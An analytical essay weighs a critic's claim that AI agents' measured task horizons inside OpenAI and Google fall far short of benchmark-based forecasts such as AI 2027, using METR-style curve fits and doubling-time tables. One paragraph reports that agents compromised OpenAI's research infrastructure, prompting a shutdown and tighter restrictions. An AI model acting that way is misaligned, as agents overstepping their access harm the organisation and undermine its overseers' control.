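OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found some evidence of such a change outside the company. The share of individual customers who asked OpenAI's coding tool to do at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. The table understates the improvement if researchers also began to hand over harder tasks within each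 band, and overstates it if they learned which tasks agents are good at.

### From success rates to a horizon

METR's curve can turn these percentages into a time horizon. Put each band at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones. The October figures then give a slope $\beta$ of 0.66 and a 50% horizon $h$ of about 2.2 hours. Since the odds of success at 80% are four to one, the 80% horizon is

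$$h_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta},$$

which comes to about 16 minutes. Naam's figures are in the same range. His comparison for 1 September implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The 12 minutes describe what an agent does reliably with no help. This helps explain why the figure is so far below OpenAI's September announcement of an "automated research intern", which works under human direction and can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes leaves out most of the long tasks that agents helped to finish.

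Agents can be very valuable even with a short 80% horizon, because a researcher can check the result and try again. According to EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them.

The length of task AI can complete without human help is still the right measure for a forecast that AI will replace researchers, but it is a poor guide to how much AI speeds them up.

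### What the ratios compare

Naam needed a forecast to set against these horizons, and METR hadn't measured every model that the companies use. He therefore relied on a conversion from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), the score that combines many benchmarks. A conversion of this kind starts from models that have both an ECI score $E$ and a horizon measured by METR, and fits a line:

$$\log_2 h = a + bE.$$

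The line converts any model's ECI score into a predicted horizon. For the companies' own models, Naam's predicted 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models on 1 September, the line predicted 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's.

Critics objected that the ECI might not be the right measure, and the ratios depend heavily on it. An error of $\Delta$ points in the score multiplies the estimated horizon by $2^{b\Delta}$. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a score that places a model six months too far ahead makes its estimated horizon 3.2 times too long.

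METR's direct measurements suggest that Naam's conversion overestimates horizons. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. METR's 80% horizons have typically been about five times shorter, which would make the longest one about five and a half hours. Naam's conversion gives almost 27 hours at 80% success, two months earlier. METR's new tasks may be unusually hard, which would explain some of the difference. But if the conversion is five times too high for every model, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about 7-fold, and the 41-fold gap to about 8-fold.

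OpenAI and METR may also base their task lengths on different people. METR mostly times outside engineers, who were 5 to 18 times slower on METR's own code than the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would need, a task it files under one hour could count as many hours on METR's chart. That could explain all of a sevenfold gap and much of a 33-fold one.

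The objection about the ECI is a strong one against the exact ratios, but it does less damage to Naam's broader point, because he is complaining about benchmark scores that are a poor guide to performance on real tasks.

Naam also tests the original *AI 2027* scenario, whose predicted horizon is 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. With internal horizons of 9 to 12 minutes, those ratios imply a prediction of roughly 20 hours. But the scenario's horizons refer to METR's kind of task, for which METR's results suggest five or six hours. *AI 2027* was therefore too high by a factor of about four on the tasks it was forecasting. The rest of the 111-fold gap comes from the difference between those tasks and the work inside the companies.

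### A gap in level

If benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work by a constant factor, the delay follows in the same way as for errors in METR's human times. Even a very large factor costs only a few years:

| Gap | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 (OpenAI, if the conversion is five times too high) | 2.8 | 10 months | 20 months |
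| 33 (OpenAI) | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 41 (Google) | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |
| 111 (*AI 2027* against OpenAI) | 6.8 | 24 months | 48 months |

A delay of 18 months matters a great deal to someone who expects a fully automated researcher in 2027, but much less to someone who says "within ten years". It offers little support for the view that AGI is many decades away.

### A gap in growth

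Naam's second claim, that the gap between the forecasts and real work is widening, would be far more damaging to the trendline argument if true. Going from a 12-minute horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 9.7 doublings, which would take just under three years at 3.6 months per doubling but more than fifteen years at 19 months.

The 19 months isn't an arbitrary figure. It is what OpenAI's two bands give if one fits METR's curve separately to the March and October data and compares the 80% horizons. But the result is extremely fragile, as two other reasonable ways of reading the same four percentages show:

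| Assumption | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate slope for each month | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| METR's slope of 0.86 in both months | 8 minutes | 30 minutes | 3.6 months |
| Separate slopes, and a fifth of the tasks are impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

With METR's usual slope, horizons inside OpenAI grew at the same rate as METR's latest trend. But every success rate in the two bands is below 50%, so an 80% horizon lies far outside them, and a small change in slope changes it a lot. The 50% horizon requires less extrapolation. In the separate fits, it grew from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's trend since early 2026 but faster than its original trend of one doubling every seven months. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would resolve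 this uncertainty much better than any choice of curve.

The last row of the table concerns another of the objections that Naam takes up, that some of the tasks were impossible. Researchers ask agents to fix bugs that have some other cause, or to make an idea work that doesn't. METR's tasks are mostly ones that somebody has completed. If a share $q$ of real tasks can't be done by anyone, an agent that succeeds on a fraction $p$ of the possible ones will score only

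$$(1-q)\,p.$$

If $q$, the share of impossible tasks, is 20%, even a perfect agent could not score above 80%. Nobody has published a good estimate of $q$, so the 20% is only an illustration. Correcting for it lengthens OpenAI's October horizon by a factor of 2.7, which removes about 1.4 of the five doublings in the gap. The correction has a much bigger effect on growth, cutting the doubling time from 19 months to six. Anyone making a claim about *80%* horizons needs to answer this objection above all, because impossible tasks distort horizons most at that threshold.

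Naam's comparison also covers only about four months, from June to October. METR's latest trend would predict only slightly more than one doubling in that time, and a modest error at either end could hide most of that growth.

Those were unusual months at OpenAI, too. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. From 7 August it required staff to run its Astra model in more secure environments. If researchers had less access to their strongest agents that summer, success would have risen more slowly than the agents' abilities. (A skeptic could fairly reply that security problems are part of real work and may well get worse.)

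Naam has therefore found a substantial gap in level, though probably smaller than his ratios suggest. His evidence for a gap in growth is weak, because the success rate doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other over the seven months from March.

### Whether Anthropic is far ahead

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies Naam examined. Such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's horizon with the ECI scores of its own models. It could explain part of the larger ratios, which compare OpenAI and Google with the best models anywhere or with *AI 2027*'s fictional leading company.

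Some evidence suggests a real difference between the companies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google, although AI was automating some parts of the work. A month later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But at the latest doubling time, a 33-fold gap would require a lead of about 18 months, which is implausibly long for companies whose models score so similarly on benchmarks.

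Naam writes that he used little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls its redactions to METR's report "irresponsible". His complaint is a good argument for publishing more, but it doesn't show that Anthropic isn't ahead. Advocates of the forecast also can't assume that the missing data would support it.

Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its research AI does at each level of automation. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. He also doubts that reaching 100% would change as much as people expect. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but he says they ship products only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, because it is hard to specify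 and therefore hard to hand over.

If Narayanan is right, a horizon measured on specified tasks could grow to a month or a year without producing an automated researcher. Naam's data can't test this, because they cover only tasks that researchers had already decided to delegate. OpenAI's breakdown of agent use gives the idea a little support, because high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what agents wrote in 2026. That small share might mean agents are bad at planning, or just that researchers like doing it themselves.
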